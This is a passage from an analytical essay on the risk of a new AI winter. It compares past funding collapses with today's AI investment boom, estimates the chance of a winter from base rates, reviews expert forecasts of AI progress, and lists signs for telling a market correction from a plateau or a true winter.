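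Several of these declines followed a demonstration that people had overestimated. The 1954 translation program translated sentences its makers had picked, Winograd's program handled conversations about blocks on an imaginary table, and prototype cars drove well for hours without meeting many surprises. Each worked partly because it faced far less variety than it would in ordinary use. A 1982 *Fortune* article used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a simple program work and taking it for the beginning of a truly intelligent one. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the article in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

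The early cuts were deep because AI research had few funders. ALPAC advised three agencies, Britain had one research council, and one new official at DARPA could cut AI heavily in 1987. Self-driving cars had more backers, so work continued at Waymo after Uber, Argo and Cruise dropped out.

Buyers seldom saw the cost of upkeep in a demonstration. Translation machines needed people to correct their output, DEC's staff changed half of XCON's rules every year, and robotaxis need maps and remote staff. But upkeep doesn't explain the two neural network cases, in which the training methods were inadequate.

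### What is different now

Customers pay far more for AI than in any earlier wave. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. In 1985, companies worldwide spent a little over $1 billion on AI, or roughly $3 billion in today's prices.

There are also many more funders, so no committee could end the boom as ALPAC ended research on machine translation. But these funders watch the same markets and could all withdraw at once. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November survey, in which fund managers who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points.

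Today's funders can also track AI's abilities with dozens of tests, whereas funders in 1966 and 1984 had to rely on demonstrations and expert opinion. These tests make sudden disappointment with the technology less likely, although systems do better on tests than in real jobs.

Enough money is at risk to harm the whole economy, which was never true of the earlier waves. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, predicts that the AI bubble will probably burst and cause a recession before the presidential election of November 2028. *AI boom může skončit tvrdým pádem* (Euro.cz, 2026) reports that he compares the AI boom with the railway, electricity and internet booms. He also worries about how much Americans borrow from brokers to buy shares. This debt reached $1.5 trillion in June, about 4.6 per cent of national output, compared with 3 per cent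 at the peak of the internet bubble.

Jan Vašík, a Czech fund manager, objects in the same article that many internet companies had hardly any revenue, while the largest spenders on AI have real profits. He thinks the danger is that returns will come late. An excellent investment becomes an average one if it pays for itself in seven years instead of five, even if the technology works just as well. This describes the present risk better than a comparison with expert systems does, because investors could lose heavily on AI that does what its makers promised. In a recession, even firms that were satisfied with AI would then cut their budgets for it.

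### Forecasting a winter from the base rate

One simple way to forecast winters is to ignore all these differences and count how often winters have begun. AI has been a named field for about 70 years, since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. It has had one general winter, which began in the late 1980s, or two if the disputed winter of the 1970s counts.

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, proposed a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something happened in s of the past n years, its chance of happening next year is

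p = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate from being zero for an event that has not happened yet. The chance of at least one onset in ten years is then

1 − (1 − p)^10

The first two rows of the table use all 70 years. The other two leave out winter years, since a new winter can't begin during one. The later winter is assumed to have lasted 20 years and the disputed one six.

| Winters counted | Years counted | Chance of onset per year | Chance over ten years |
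|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70 | 2/72 = 2.8% | 25% |
| Two | 70 | 3/72 = 4.2% | 35% |
| One | 50 | 2/52 = 3.8% | 32% |
| Two | 44 | 3/46 = 6.5% | 49% |

One or two events are very little evidence. Laplace's rule assumes that every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before anyone looks at the record. On that assumption, one winter in 70 years implies a 95 per cent probability that the yearly chance of a winter is between 0.3 and 7.6 per cent. The chance of at least one winter in ten years would then be between 3 and 55 per cent.

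Historians don't agree on the count either. Muehlhauser notes that some histories start the first winter around 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared and DARPA's AI funding fell. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes 1966 to 1973 as "a dose of reality". Nils Nilsson, who worked at SRI during the period, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

The rule also treats every year alike, although a winter can only follow a period of high spending. One could count booms instead. If one boom ended in the 1970s without a general winter and another ended in the 1980s with one, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent, that the present boom will end in a general winter. This estimate does not cover when that would happen. Both methods use the same history, which gives no reason to prefer either.

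Finally, the count concerns funding and interest, not technical progress. Chess programs and cheque readers improved greatly during the winter that began in the 1980s, so the 25 per cent chance of a winter should not be read as the chance that AI stops improving. The 25 and 35 per cent figures are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the present boom. For anyone who does know about it, the current evidence should count for much more than these figures.

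### Have AI forecasts always been too optimistic?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources to test the common argument that today's forecasts must be too optimistic because AI researchers have always promised too much. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much there was even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later still. The field's most famous optimists were therefore not typical of it, at least by then.

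After about 1973, few experts talked about reaching human-level AI within the next few decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs. If he is right, an AI winter can happen even when the field's aims are modest, because the worst one followed promises about expert systems, not general AI.

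He also warns against drawing firm conclusions from the predictions researchers have collected. About 70 per cent of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In a later essay, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead in any field, because many are too vague to check.

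Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, when he attacked the AI methods of the day in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965). But Muehlhauser isn't sure he would have believed Dreyfus at the time, when many AI researchers dismissed him.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance, the public 40.8 per cent and superforecasters 45 per cent.

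These figures do not estimate the chance of a plateau, because the survey had no scenario in which progress stopped or went backwards. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes, as cheaply and reliably as people. The survey also combined software with robots, so someone who expected rapid progress in one and little in the other had to choose the best overall match. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the results may not represent experts in general.

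An earlier survey shows how much the wording matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* asked panelists to predict what other panelists would say, and reported 28 per cent for slow progress and 23 per cent for rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out that it had presented these answers as ordinary probabilities.

The survey of April and May 2026 is more informative about a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. One can work out the pace that the experts' median answers imply:

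1. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, or one every seven months.
2. They expected 8 hours in 2030. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, spread over about three and a half years, or one nearly every three years.

The experts therefore expected progress to continue at the familiar pace until the end of 2026 and then slow to about a fifth of that pace. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling about every 15 months after 2026. The two medians may come from different people, and few of them probably calculated doubling times. Still, the answers fit the OECD's scenario of slowing progress much better than its scenario of stalled progress.

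The same panel expected general AI much later. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI existed, with a median date of 2050 if they did. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. To qualify, a system had to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a late date may reflect a few tasks that remain hard for AI rather than a general slowdown.

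AI has recently progressed faster than many forecasters expected. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost what the panel expected by the end of the year. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after that survey closed, though this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

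Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these seven famous problems carries a $1 million prize. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a comparable feat. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems, although fully checking the solution could take years.

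Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had been too cautious except the heads of AI companies, whose predictions for the next six months came true in six to 18 months. He had argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion, but his numbers are easy to check. He admits that his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

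These misses are good evidence that forecasters adjusted too slowly to the faster progress since 2024. They are weak evidence that the pace will last, because someone who predicts a slowdown every year will be wrong until one comes. The failed predictions of the 1960s were too optimistic, so no single correction, up or down, would have improved AI forecasts throughout the field's history.

Forecasters think a slowdown in AI would lead to more deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million in 2023, so the median expert expects deaths to fall either way.

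### How to tell a correction, a plateau and a winter apart

Share prices could fall in all three cases, so other signs matter more. The 4-point threshold below comes from the earlier estimate of how Epoch AI's index would change if compute growth and algorithmic progress both slowed sharply.

| What to watch | Financial correction | Plateau in ability | True winter | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
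| AI shares | Fall, then sound firms recover | May hold up | Stay low for years | Down from their peaks, with some recovery |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing | Grows as use spreads | Falls for more than a year | Strong growth at Anthropic, flat at OpenAI since September |
| Capital spending | Weak borrowers cut | Firms cut once new models stop paying off | The largest firms cut year after year | No large firm has announced a cut for 2027 |
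| Rent for older AI chips | Dips | Roughly holds | Collapses | Rising |
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | Rises as before | Rises less than 4 points in a year | May still rise slowly | Rising about 14 points a year |
| Research jobs and grants | Mostly steady | Steady at first | Shrink for years, and researchers rename their work | Too early to tell |

So far, the events of autumn 2026 fit a correction best. Mint's *After the crypto crash, is Wall Street heading for another tech bubble?* reports that Nasdaq 100 companies were trading at about 18 times their expected earnings in early December, close to the lowest level since 2020. Either share prices have already lost much of their excess, or investors doubt that the companies will earn that much. Two months is too short to rule out a winter, though, since the Nasdaq took 31 months to reach its lowest point after the internet bubble.

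It is easy to announce a plateau too early, as some people did in 2024 when the gains from pre-training shrank. A convincing plateau would have to last at least a year, appear on tests where scores can still rise, and affect several developers.

Robotics could have a winter during a software boom, so it needs separate warning signs. The most useful signs would be whether factories that have tried humanoid robots order more of them without subsidies, and whether robotaxis drive more miles with less human help.

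Debt trouble will probably appear first at companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips, and Gensler also expects these companies to fail first. IBTimes UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'* reports that CoreWeave earned $207 million from its operations in the third quarter but owed $846 million in net interest. Its competitor Nebius plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 and expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion. If such a company went bankrupt and a new owner kept renting out its chips, its lenders and shareholders would have suffered a correction, much like those of Global Crossing. If nobody wanted to rent the chips even at a low price, a winter would be much more likely.
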